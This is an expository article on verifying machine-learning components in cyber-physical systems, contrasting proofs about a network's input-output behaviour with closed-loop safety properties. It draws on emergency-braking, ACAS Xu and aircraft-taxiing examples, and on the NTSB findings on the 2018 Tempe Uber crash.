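# Component-level and system-level verification of machine-learning components in cyber-physical systems

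## Machine-learning components in a control loop

In a cyber-physical system, such as an autopilot, an insulin pump or the brakes of a modern car, software senses and controls a physical process. Engineers can often reason mathematically about the whole system when people wrote the software's rules and the physics follows known equations. Many newer designs put a neural network between the sensor and the control software. This network, called a perception network, turns a camera image into something the software can use, such as the label "obstacle" or a distance in metres. Its rules come from training on example images rather than from a programmer.

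Suppose a car's automatic emergency brakes come on only when an image classifier labels the object ahead as an obstacle. To prove that the car is safe, its maker could try to prove that the classifier correctly labels every image in some stated set, or that the car never hits what is in front of it. These statements concern different mathematical objects, the classifier and the car, and a proof of one is not a proof of the other.

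### The closed loop

In *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017) describe the braking car as a loop. The environment contains the obstacle, the road, the light and the weather. A camera captures this scene, and the perception network turns the image into a label or an estimate. The controller, usually a short piece of conventional code, combines this output with the car's speed and issues a braking command. The command acts on the physical process, called the plant, which here is the vehicle with its brakes and transmission. The vehicle slows down or fails to, its distance to the obstacle changes, and the camera takes its next image from a new position.

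Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, compress all this into one line:

x(k+1) = D( x(k), C( P( x(k), e(k) ) ) )

At step k, the system has a state x(k), which for the car is its distance to the obstacle and its speed, and the environment has a condition e(k). The camera P produces an image from x(k) and e(k). C, which contains both the perception network and the control rule, maps the image to a command. The dynamics D then give the next state. The environment has its own symbol because the same state can produce different images. For example, when an aircraft is two metres left of a painted line, its camera produces different images at noon and in the rain. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) models this variation by treating the camera as a map from each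 state to a probability distribution over images.

The image at step k+1 depends on x(k+1), which depends on the network's output at step k, so an error in that output affects later images. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) uses a braking model with time steps of 0.05 seconds. In each step the distance d falls by 0.05v, and the speed v falls by 0.05(2.53 + 5.40u), where u is a braking command between 0 and 1. If a car is doing 20 m/s, 30 m from a stationary obstacle, and one misread frame produces u = 0 instead of u = 1, the car is 0.27 m/s faster after that step than it should be. One step later it is 1.35 cm closer to the obstacle than it should be, and the camera takes a very slightly different picture.

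A single misread frame hardly matters. If the misreading lasts a second, or twenty frames, the car ends that second 5.4 m/s too fast and about 2.6 m too close. The obstacle is 30 m away at the start, and full braking from that point would have stopped the car within about 26 m, but braking a second late takes more than 38 m in total. Whether the misreading lasts that long again depends on the loop, because the obstacle fills more of the frame as the car approaches, and the network may or may not classify the larger shape correctly.

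### System, environment, property

Formal verification uses mathematical proof, mostly by algorithm, to check a design against a precise statement of what it must do. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) starts from its three standard inputs: a model S of the system, a model E of the environment, and a property Φ. The verifier determines whether S, running together with E, satisfies Φ. It typically returns a counterexample, an execution that violates Φ, when the answer is no, and some tools return a certificate that others can check when the answer is yes.

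For the braking car, S contains the vehicle's dynamics, the controller and the perception network with its trained parameters. E covers whatever the car may meet, and Φ is the requirement, for instance that the car stops before it reaches the obstacle. To make the problem checkable by computer, Akinwande and colleagues also specify the initial states (distances from 0 to 60 m, speeds from 0 to 30 m/s), the time horizon (238 steps, or 11.9 seconds), the unsafe states (distance zero or less), the goal (speed zero or less), and a set of environmental conditions such as lighting and weather. A positive verification result then applies to every initial state and environmental condition in those sets, but not to conditions left out of them.

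The camera is hard to fit into this scheme. It is part of the car, but its output depends on the scene, and no formula gives the image a real camera will record at a given distance and time. Someone therefore has to model the camera and the scene, and Akinwande and colleagues point out that the guarantee carries over to the real system only to the extent that this model is faithful.

Verifiers of ordinary software often handle an uncertain environment by deliberately including more behaviours in E than can really occur. A proof of safety still holds, because it covers the real behaviours too, but a counterexample may rest on something that could never happen. Seshia and colleagues expect this problem to be severe for a car in rush-hour traffic, where a model that lets other vehicles do anything at all would produce too many spurious bug reports to be useful.

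### Testing, falsification and proof

Three kinds of work go under the name of verification, and their answers differ in strength.

Testing means running the system, or a simulation of it, from chosen starting conditions and checking each run against Φ. For example, in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) set an aircraft's starting position and heading, the clouds, the rain and the time of day in a flight simulator, and let the system steer for 30 seconds. Each run produces a trace, the record of the system's states over time. One trace that violates Φ is enough to show that the simulated system is unsafe, but a trace that satisfies Φ covers only one of infinitely many starting points.

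Dreossi and colleagues define the falsification problem as finding an initial state and a sequence of inputs whose resulting trace does not satisfy a given property. Falsification differs from plain testing in that it commonly uses the results of earlier runs to choose the next, moving towards those that came closest to a violation. Finding a violation has the same force as a failed test. Finding none does not prove the system correct, however long the search ran, because the next run might have violated the property. For the models they consider, which have strongly nonlinear dynamics and components whose internals are hidden, Dreossi and colleagues write that one cannot expect a proof of correctness at all.

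Only methods that cover every run of the model at once can provide a proof of safety. A common method is to compute the reachable set, which contains all the states the system can reach from the given initial states, and check that it contains no unsafe state. The exact set is nearly always too hard to compute, so the algorithms compute a larger set that is guaranteed to contain it. If the larger set contains no unsafe state, neither does the exact set, and the proof succeeds. If the larger set does contain an unsafe state, the result is inconclusive. For example, if a car always stops between 0.3 and 5 m short of an obstacle but the computed bounds are −0.5 and 6 m, the proof fails even though the car is safe, because the negative bound allows for a collision.

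In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) divide the state space into small rectangular cells, bound the commands that the controller can issue within each cell, and work out which cells the system might enter next. A cell is safe, and gets the value 0, if no chain of such steps leads from it to an unsafe cell. Every other cell gets the value 1, which they call inconclusive rather than unsafe.

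Later tools also search for unsafe runs, so they can show that a system is unsafe as well as prove that it is safe. Cai and colleagues sort their cells into those that simulation shows to be unsafe, those that reachability analysis proves safe, and those on which they reach no conclusion. Akinwande and colleagues use the same division and name the classes "falsified", "verified" and "unresolved". They label a whole cell "falsified" after one confirmed unsafe run, even if most of the states in it are safe. This is conservative, since it can only shrink the region they certify.

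Researchers use these terms more loosely in the literature. Seshia and colleagues apply "formal verification" to any technique that uses some aspect of formal methods, including simulation that searches for violations of a formally stated property. A paper with "verification" in its title may therefore report such a search without any proof.

### Emergency braking and aircraft taxiing

Two examples recur throughout this field, and each exists in several versions.

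In the first braking model of Dreossi and colleagues, a car approaches a stationary vehicle at up to 40 miles per hour from at most 60 m away. Radar measures the distance up to 30 m. Beyond that range, the car relies on a camera and an image classifier, which only has to decide whether an obstacle is present. The controller computes a time to collision from the speeds, the distance and the classifier's label, and uses it to switch between four modes: safe, warning, braking, and full braking to soften an unavoidable crash. The colour images measure 1000 by 600 pixels, so the classifier has 256 to the power of 1,800,000 possible inputs. Dreossi and colleagues built a second version in a driving simulator made by the online school Udacity, where the network has to recognise cows on the road and the car brakes whenever the network detects one.

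Cai and colleagues use a different car, which has no radar. Akinwande and colleagues, who adopted the benchmark, report that the car's network estimates the distance in metres from a frame of only 32 by 32 pixels. A second, smaller network turns that estimate and the true speed into a braking command twenty times a second. The perception errors are therefore errors in distance, which can be half a metre or twenty metres, whereas the 2017 classifier can miss a vehicle or report one that is not there.

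The taxiing example is TaxiNet, an experimental system that Boeing developed for a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. It keeps an aircraft on the centreline of a runway or taxiway. A neural network takes each image from a forward-facing camera on the right wing and estimates the cross-track error, which is the sideways distance from the centreline, and the heading error, which is the angle between the aircraft's direction and the centreline. A conventional controller converts these two estimates into a steering angle.

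Most proofs concern a reduced version of this system. *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020) describes it: a Cessna 208B taxis at 5 m/s in a flight simulator, the camera supplies one image per second, and the network has just 32 hidden units. Katz and colleagues shrink each image to 8 by 16 grey pixels, which leaves 128 numbers as the network's input. They write p for the cross-track position, θ for the heading error and φ for the steering angle, and the aircraft moves by

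p ← p + vΔt sin θ
θ ← θ + (v/L)Δt tan φ

where v is the speed, Δt the time step and L = 5 m the distance between the front and back wheels. The controller is proportional, which means that it steers against the estimated error in proportion to its size:

φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ

The values of p and θ in the last formula are the network's estimates. If the aircraft is on the positive side of the line and the estimates are right, φ is negative, the aircraft turns back toward the line, and p shrinks. If the network gets the sign of p wrong, the same formula can turn the aircraft, and the camera with it, away from the line. The steering angle then stays fixed until the next image arrives one second later, when the aircraft has travelled five metres.

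Boeing's own networks are far larger. The one that Păsăreanu and colleagues analyse has 24 layers and takes colour images of 360 by 200 pixels. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) describes a pipeline with about 100 layers, more than two million parameters and a controller that is not purely proportional. The requirement also varies. Fremont and colleagues report that Boeing asked for the aircraft to stay within 1.5 m of the centreline. Păsăreanu and colleagues use limits of 8 m and 35 degrees, which their industrial partner also supplied, and Cai and colleagues put the edge of the runway at 10 m. A claim to have verified the taxiing system therefore means little unless it specifies the network, controller and limit.

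### Component-level and system-level properties

A component-level property is a property of the network's inputs and outputs alone. Katz and colleagues give the general form that network verifiers accept: if the input x lies in a set X, then the output f(x) lies outside a set Y. For the braking car, X might be all the images that differ by at most ε in any pixel from an image x₀ of a stopped vehicle, and Y might contain only the label "no obstacle". The property holds if no such change to the image makes the network miss the vehicle. Its variables are pixels and labels, and a verifier needs only the network and x₀ to check it.

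A system-level property is a property of the closed loop's behaviour over time, in physical quantities. Seshia (2021), in the talk *Formal Specification for Machine Learning Systems*, gives the one for the braking car as

G( dist(ego vehicle, env object) > Δ )

Here the ego vehicle is the car under study, Δ is a minimum distance, and G is an operator of temporal logic (introduced in a later section) that means "at every moment of the run". Seshia notes that the neural network's inputs and outputs do not appear in the formula. To check the formula, a verifier needs models of the network, the vehicle, the controller, the camera and the road.

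## What a proof about the network alone establishes

To prove a component-level property, a verifier must show that the network's output f(x) lies in a set Y of acceptable outputs for every input x in a set X. Most verifiers do this by looking for a counterexample, an input in X whose output falls outside Y. If the verifier rules out every counterexample, the property holds for all of X, including inputs nobody would have tested.

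### Local robustness and other properties

The property that researchers most often check on image networks is local robustness. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, call a network δ-locally robust at an input x₀ if, for every input x,

‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ δ implies label(x) = label(x₀)

The expression on the left is the largest difference between x and x₀ in any single coordinate, so every pixel may change by up to δ independently of the others. For a network that outputs a number, such as a distance, the second condition becomes |f(x) − f(x₀)| ≤ ε for some small ε. The set X is huge even when δ is tiny. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and if each may stay the same or move up or down by one brightness level out of 255, X contains 3³⁰⁷² images, a number with 1,466 digits.

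Local robustness compares the network's outputs with one another, not with the actual scene. If the braking car's classifier misses a stopped vehicle in x₀, a robustness proof shows that it misses the vehicle in all the neighbouring images too. The proof also covers only inputs near x₀. Katz, Barrett and colleagues define a global version, in which any two inputs within δ of each other must produce similar outputs, but they could prove it only for small networks.

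*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes other properties, drawn from an annual competition in which verifiers run on the same problems and on hardware of equal cost. Monotonicity requires the output to move in a fixed direction when an input grows. Collins Aerospace proposed it for a network that estimates the remaining life of an aircraft component. The MetaRoom benchmark requires a classifier to keep its label while the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by a tiny fraction of a degree. Its proposers calculate the lowest and highest value each pixel takes during the movement, and the verifier checks every image within those limits. Invariance to lighting can be stated in the same form if X contains every version of x₀ up to, say, 20 per cent brighter or darker.

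Some distortions, such as the shearing of handwritten digits, have no simple formula. For shearing, researchers trained a generative network to produce the sheared images, placed it in front of the classifier, and verified the two as a single network.

### How verifiers work

Most of these networks consist of layers of nodes. Each node computes a weighted sum of the values in the layer before it and usually applies the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Here is a network with two inputs and two such nodes:

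h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
y = h1 − h2

Suppose that x1 lies in [0.4, 0.6] and x2 in [0.1, 0.3], and that the property to prove is that y exceeds 0.1.

The simplest method, interval bound propagation, computes a range for each node, layer by layer. The sum x1 + x2 lies between 0.5 and 0.9, and the difference x1 − x2 between 0.1 and 0.5. Both are positive, so the ReLUs leave them unchanged, and y lies between 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 and 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The proof fails because these bounds include y = 0. Yet the property is true, because y = (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2) = 2·x2, which lies between 0.2 and 0.6. The bounds are too wide because the method computes the ranges of h1 and h2 separately, even though both nodes use the same x1. For y to be 0, h1 and h2 would both have to be 0.5, but the first requires x1 = 0.4 and the second x1 = 0.6.

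Linear bound propagation avoids this by bounding each node with linear expressions in the inputs instead of plain numbers. In the example, the expressions are exact, x1 cancels, and the verifier obtains y = 2·x2.

The method becomes approximate when the input z of a ReLU can have either sign. Let x2 range over [0.1, 0.5] instead. Now z = x1 − x2 lies between −0.1 and 0.5, and no single linear expression equals ReLU(z) over that range. The verifier therefore uses a straight line that lies above it, here the line through the two end points, which gives h2 ≤ (5/6)(z + 0.1). It follows that

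y ≥ (x1 + 11·x2 − 0.5)/6

and the right-hand side is smallest at x1 = 0.4 and x2 = 0.1, where it equals about 0.167. The true minimum of y is still 0.2. The relaxed bound is good enough to prove that y exceeds 0.1 but not that it exceeds 0.18.

To close such gaps, verifiers use branch and bound, which splits the problem into cases and bounds each one separately. If x1 − x2 is at least zero, then y = 2·x2, which is at least 0.2. If it is at most zero, then h2 = 0 and y = x1 + x2, which is at least 0.5. Both bounds exceed 0.18, so the proof is complete. A verifier can also split the inputs. In the first version of the example, after cutting the range of x1 into four equal pieces, a verifier can prove that y is at least 0.15 in every piece, even with plain intervals. Input splitting suits networks with few inputs. For image networks, which have thousands of inputs, tools generally split on the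 ReLUs.

Splitting on n undecided ReLUs can produce up to 2ⁿ cases. Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. Verifiers therefore run with a time limit and end with a proof, a counterexample or no answer. Kaulen and colleagues report that the best tools have converged on linear bound propagation with branch and bound, run on graphics processors.

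### ACAS Xu, where engineers could write the properties

The best-known case in this field is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers first stored the system's decisions in a lookup table of more than 2 GB, which raised concerns about memory on certified avionics hardware. They then explored an early prototype that replaces the table with 45 small networks, which take up less than 3 MB in all. Each network receives five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the angle to the intruder, the intruder's relative heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. It returns a score for each of five advisories, and the system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. One advisory is "clear of conflict", which means no turn is necessary. The other four are weak turns (1.5 degrees per second) and strong turns (3 degrees per second) to the left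 or right. The previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation determine which network runs.

Because these inputs are physical quantities, engineers could write down what the networks should do in each situation, which nobody can do for the pixels of a camera image. Katz, Barrett and colleagues list ten properties. The third covers an intruder that is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft, when both are travelling at 960 feet per second or more. In these situations, the network must never give "clear of conflict" the lowest score.

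They checked the properties with their own verifier, Reluplex, which extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear inequalities. Reluplex gives each node one variable for its value before the ReLU and one for its value after it, and temporarily allows pairs of values that don't satisfy the ReLU function. It repairs these pairs one by one, and splits into cases only after repairing the same node several times.

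Reluplex proved the third and fourth properties on all 42 networks to which they apply, and the first on 41 of 45. It ran out of time on the seventh property, which is that the network never advises a strong turn when vertical separation is large. It found a counterexample to the eighth, an input for which a network's output differed from the lookup table. The researchers expected retraining to correct this discrepancy.

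The second property requires that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advisory when the intruder is far away and much slower. It failed on 35 of the 36 networks tested. After examining the failures, the researchers judged the networks' behaviour acceptable, because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advisory. The fault was in the property, which required something the system did not need. Only a failed proof revealed this, even though the networks have just five well-understood inputs.

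### What network verifiers handle today

Verification tools are now much faster than Reluplex was. Reluplex needed more than four and a half days of computation for the 41 proofs of the first property. At VNN-COMP 2025, the ten ACAS Xu properties made up 186 problems with a limit of 116 seconds each, and three tools solved all of them, including the one on which Reluplex had timed out.

The newest edition is much broader. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list 13 tools and 3,618 problems on 553 networks. A new specification language allows one property to refer to several runs of the same network, which monotonicity and global robustness need. The winner in both years was α,β-CROWN. In the main track of 2025 it solved 2,575 of 2,699 problems, or 95 per cent, but 1,080 of these concerned small sentence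 classifiers with 4,000 parameters. Its results on other benchmarks varied widely:

| Benchmark | Network | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Solved by α,β-CROWN, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 100% |
| LinearizeNN | Taxiing controller with image generator | 203,000 | 4 | 100% |
| MetaRoom | Indoor object classifier | 0.5–7.4 million | 5,376 | 99% |
| TinyImageNet | Image classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 87.5% |
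| CIFAR-100 | Image classifier | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 64.5% |
| ViT | Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 62.5% |
| VGGNet16 | Image classifier | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 100% |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. VGGNet16 is by far the largest network here, but it has only 18 problems, and in some of them only one pixel can vary. The vision transformers are much smaller but much harder to verify, partly because they contain functions more complicated than ReLU. The CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and ViT benchmarks exclude problems that a basic form of bound propagation could solve, so the percentages do not apply to ordinary images. A problem also counts as solved if the verifier finds a counterexample. On a traffic-sign benchmark, α,β-CROWN solved 43 of 45 problems, all by showing that the network was not robust.

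A verifier is software and may report a proof that does not exist. On CIFAR-100, the tool NNV reported 190 proofs out of 200. When the organisers accepted counterexamples that hold up to a small rounding tolerance, 19 of the 190 proofs turned out to be wrong. Another benchmark consists entirely of false properties with well-hidden counterexamples, yet two tools reported proofs for 12 and 18 of its 50 problems. Kaulen and colleagues want future competitions to require proofs that others can check. The need has grown, since the developers of vibecheck, the runner-up in 2026, built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

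### ACAS Xu in the closed loop

All ten ACAS Xu properties concern a single run of a network, and none is about collisions. In the third property, two aircraft at most 1,800 feet apart approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they meet in under a second. In that time, a strong turn moves an aircraft only about 22 feet sideways. The usual definition of a near mid-air collision is a horizontal distance below 500 feet without vertical separation. If the two aircraft are at the same altitude, the near-collision will happen even if the network satisfies the property.

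In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) set out to prove that the whole system avoids such encounters. They assumed, in the system's favour, that its sensors are perfect, the aircraft follows each advisory exactly and immediately, both aircraft keep a constant speed, and the intruder flies straight. The networks issue a new advisory every second. The two aircraft always start more than 60,760 feet apart, outside the system's operating range, and their speeds cover the full range for which the networks were designed.

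Their method, quantized state backreachability, rounds positions, speeds and headings to a grid before each run of a network, so all states in one grid cell lead to the same advisory. The verifier can therefore find a network's advisory for a cell by running it once, whatever the network's size or architecture, and needs no bound propagation. The analysis works backwards from a small set of near-collision states. It computes exactly which states could have led there one second earlier, keeps only those in which the rounded network issues the advisory in question, and repeats the step. If the chain reaches a valid starting position, the rounded system is unsafe, and Bak and Tran replay the encounter with the original networks. If no chain from any near-collision state gets that far, the rounded system is safe. When the rounded system fails but the replay does not, they make the grid finer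 and try again.

With a coarse grid, the search usually found near-collisions in under a minute, and the replays confirmed them for the original networks. In one case, the aircraft is slow and the intruder fast. The network commands a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, but the turn comes too late. Bak and Tran suggest extending the range and retraining. In a second case, which worried them more, the aircraft is already moving away from the intruder's path, and the system turns it back into it. In a third, the advisory switches from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the near-collision, when the intruder's angle wraps around from −π to π. The aircraft's surroundings barely change, but the network's angle input jumps, which Bak and Tran consider a likely cause.

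The favourable assumptions make these findings stronger, since a slow pilot or a noisy sensor cannot explain them. Random simulation would have missed the more extreme cases. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters at equal altitude and found about 17 near-collisions per batch. The aircraft itself flew no faster than 452 feet per second in any of these near-collisions, whereas the backward search found one at 882.

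Bak and Tran did obtain a safety proof for aircraft that fly at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, after checking 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes. The same assumptions weaken this result, because real intruders manoeuvre and real sensors are noisy. The proof also covers only the system with the rounding step, so an aircraft would have to include that step for the proof to apply. The analysis checks for near-collisions only once per second, but two aircraft approaching head-on at a combined 2,400 feet per second cross the whole 1,000-foot danger zone in less than half a second, so they could cross it between checks. Bak and Tran note that known techniques could extend the method to continuous time.

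## Why a perception network lacks an adequate specification

ACAS Xu receives distances, angles and speeds, but a perception network receives pixels. Suppose a network f has to detect pedestrians, and X is the set of all images its camera can record. A complete specification would read

for every x in X: f(x) = "pedestrian" if and only if pedestrian(x)

Nobody knows how to write the condition pedestrian(x), which must state, in terms of brightness values alone, when an image shows a pedestrian. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia and colleagues call specifications of learned components hard to write, and perhaps impossible if the task is a version of the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human.

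A hand-written detector would also lack an adequate specification, because the difficulty lies in the task. Seshia, Desai and colleagues note in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks* that traditional, complete specifications do apply to networks that learn tasks such as sorting. The output must contain the same numbers as the input, in ascending order, and anyone can check this without knowing how the network sorts. But checking whether an image shows a pedestrian requires a person or another perception system, which has no specification either.

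It may be impossible to specify a perception network's correct output as a function of the image alone, because whether a pedestrian is present is a fact about the street. From 100 m away at night, a person in dark clothes and a post may produce the same few dark pixels, so two scenes with different correct labels can produce the same image. Any rule that maps each image to one label is then wrong for one of those scenes.

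### Labelled images as a specification

In practice, developers specify perception by example. People label m images, and the specification becomes f(xᵢ) = yᵢ for i = 1, …, m. Training adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the average loss, which measures how far the outputs are from the labels. The m equations don't constrain the network's output on any other image. A lookup table that stores the labelled images with their labels and returns "no pedestrian" for every other image satisfies all m equations.

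To generalize from the m labelled images to the road, developers assume that the images the car will encounter come from the same probability distribution as the labelled ones. The survey by Seshia and colleagues treats such assumptions as specifications and suggests writing them as probabilistic programs, which generate scenes at random according to stated rules. If the assumption holds, the error rate on new labelled images estimates the error rate on the road. But this error rate is an average, and a verifier needs a statement about every image in a set.

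Local robustness provides a specification by extending the m labelled images to m small neighbourhoods of radius δ. There are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible colour images of 32 by 32 pixels. If each value may move by one brightness level, a million neighbourhoods contain at most about 10¹⁴⁷² of these images. This comparison exaggerates the problem, because most of the other images are noise that no camera would record. However, the next frame of the same video will usually fall outside the neighbourhood too. When a car moves two metres, the edges in the picture shift, and the pixels along them may change by dozens of levels.

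### Robust but wrong

A classifier that outputs "no obstacle" for every image satisfies the local robustness property at every x₀, and the global one, for any δ, because its output never changes. However, a car that relied on it would not brake for obstacles. Researchers usually avoid this case by checking robustness only around images that the network labels correctly.

Robustness can contradict correctness. In a photograph x₀ of a pedestrian in dark clothes on a dark road, the figure may differ from the road behind it by at most δ in every pixel. Replacing the figure's pixels with those of the road produces an image of an empty road within δ of x₀, so robustness requires the network to report a pedestrian there too. Proving this property therefore proves that the network is wrong about the empty road. A small enough δ avoids the conflict, but the limit depends on the contrast in each image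 and is lowest for the pedestrians who are hardest to see.

Distance in pixels is also a poor measure of how much a scene has changed. If the pedestrian wears a white coat instead of a black one, or a cloud covers the sun, many pixels change by large amounts while the correct label stays the same. The survey by Seshia and colleagues therefore proposes semantic robustness. A vector s describes the scene, including the road users, their properties and the state of the road, and a renderer R turns s into an image. The property is

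if s ≈ s′, then f(R(s)) ≈ f(R(s′)), for all s and s′

The variables now have a physical meaning, so an engineer can decide which changes should not matter. But someone has to supply R, and the property covers only the images that R can produce. The constant classifier also satisfies this property.

How the controller uses a perception network's output determines which changes in the image should not affect that output. A network that only reports whether there is a car ahead should give the same output when the car appears twice as large, but one that estimates the distance to the car must give a different output, because apparent size is one of the main clues to distance.

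### Accuracy and safety

If developers measured how often the network is right instead of trying to prove it correct, a high score would still not show whether the car is safe.

A car drives at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle. It brakes at 8 m/s², so it needs 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 m to stop. The obstacle comes into view at 100 m. The camera takes ten images a second, or one every two metres. The first detection makes the car brake until it stops, whatever the network reports afterwards. The test set consists of 10,000 frames from 200 such approaches, 50 from each, and every frame shows the obstacle.

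Network A misses only 38 frames, so its accuracy is 99.62 per cent. All 38 are in a single approach, between 100 m and 26 m from the obstacle. A first detects the obstacle at 24 m, one metre too late to stop, and the car hits it at 4 m/s. If A also missed the last 12 frames of that approach, its accuracy would fall only to 99.50 per cent, but the car would hit the obstacle at the full 20 m/s. If the 38 misses had instead been in 38 different approaches, the accuracy would be the same as in the first case and the car would never crash.

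Network B detects the obstacle only in every tenth frame, so its accuracy is 10 per cent. In all 200 approaches, the car starts braking at least 82 m from the obstacle and stops at least 57 m short of it. High accuracy on single frames is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for safety.

The example favours B by assuming that its detections come at regular intervals. If each frame instead had an independent one-in-ten chance of detection, B would miss all 38 decisive frames in 0.9³⁸, or 1.8 per cent, of approaches, which is worse than A's one crash in 200. The example also leaves out reaction delays, wet roads and the traffic behind.

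The most important omission is false alarms. Every test frame shows an obstacle, so a network that always outputs "obstacle" would score 100 per cent, but its car would never move. With a latched brake, a false alarm in one frame per thousand would stop a car on an empty road every 100 seconds on average.

A designer might therefore make the brake wait for three detections in a row. B never produces two in a row, so its car now hits the obstacle at 20 m/s in every approach. In the approach where A fails, the car starts braking at 20 m and hits the obstacle at about 9 m/s. Neither network has changed, but B has gone from no crashes to 200. The designer could not have determined from B's outputs alone whether B was good enough.

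### The Tempe crash

A rule against false alarms played a part in the death of a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. The car was a Volvo XC90 with an experimental driving system from Uber, which used cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light). A woman was pushing a bicycle across the road at night, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, reconstructed from the car's data how the system had labelled her and where it expected her to go:

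| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and other | Alternately stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
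| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

The car was about 107 m from the woman and travelling at 44 mph (20 m/s) when the system first detected her. The system tracked her until the impact but never labelled her a pedestrian.

According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the system predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and a presumed goal, which depended on its label. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would normally get the goal of following that lane. An object labelled "other" got no goal, and the system treated it as stationary. Whenever the label changed, the system discarded the object's earlier positions and treated it as new, so it repeatedly lost the evidence that the pedestrian was moving across the road. A pedestrian away from a crosswalk got no goal either, but the system could predict a crossing from her measured speed if it kept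 labelling her as a pedestrian.

An accuracy score would count "other" and "bicycle" as equally wrong labels for the pedestrian, but they had different effects. The system first predicted a collision when it changed her label from "other" to "bicycle", 1.2 seconds before the impact.

By then the car was about 22 m from her. Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 m/s², and a car doing 43 mph needs about 27 m to stop at that rate. If avoiding a collision required harder braking, the software suppressed braking for one second so that it could verify the hazard or the human operator could take over. Uber told the NTSB that it added this delay because of concerns about false alarms. After that second, the collision was still unavoidable within the braking limit. The software was not designed to brake hard just to make an impact less severe, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown.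 The car hit her at 39 mph.

Other safeguards had failed or were absent. When Uber's system was driving, it switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, this braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB found that the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road and the driving system, and it included Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight of operators among the contributing factors.

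Perception was therefore not the only cause of the crash. The labels came mostly from lidar, so the case does not directly test an image network, but it does show how much the effect of a label can depend on software that a proof about the classifier would leave out. Uber later changed the system to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes. The company reported that a newer version, run on the recorded sensor data, would have started braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. That version also labelled the pedestrian correctly and contained other changes, so the result does not show how much the retained positions contributed.

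### Partial specifications

Researchers have proposed several requirements that ask for less than pedestrian(x) and more than local robustness.

*If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2022) uses human vision as the standard. It proposes that if a change to an image does not affect people's decisions, it should not affect the network's either. Experiments in which people look at degraded images determine how much degradation the network must tolerate. This justifies the size of the neighbourhood, whereas δ usually lacks a justification. One form of the requirement is that the network's answers stay correct. Another is only that they stay the same, which can be checked on unlabelled images.

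The rule requires nothing of the network on images where people also fail. In Tempe, the pedestrian becomes visible in the forward camera's recording only about two seconds before the impact, 3.6 seconds after the radar first detected her. A standard based on what people can see in that recording would have required nothing of a camera network until then. The rule also applies to one image at a time, so it cannot tell 38 misses in a row from 38 scattered ones.

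Robustness also treats all wrong labels alike. For a self-driving car, Qin, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019), in *Verification of Non-linear Specifications for Neural Networks*, consider it acceptable to mistake a dog for a cat but not a tree for another car. They give each pair of labels a distance d(i, j) and require that

Σⱼ d(i, j) P(j | x) ≤ ε

for every x near x₀, where i is the true label of x₀ and P(j | x) is the probability that the network assigns to label j. Suppose that the distance from "pedestrian" to "cyclist" is 1 and from "pedestrian" to "empty road" is 10. If the network assigns 25 per cent to "cyclist" and 5 per cent to "empty road" when it sees a pedestrian, the sum is 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75. The less likely mistake contributes twice as much.

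This captures severity, but only as a fixed table of distances between labels. In the braking example, the same missed obstacle is harmless at 100 m but can be decisive at 26 m. In Uber's software, any change of label erased an object's history, however similar the two labels were. Qin and colleagues come closer to a system-level property in another example, in which a network reads handwritten digits, a program adds them up, and the verifier bounds the expected error in the total. In a car, the network's output goes into a control loop rather than a simple sum.

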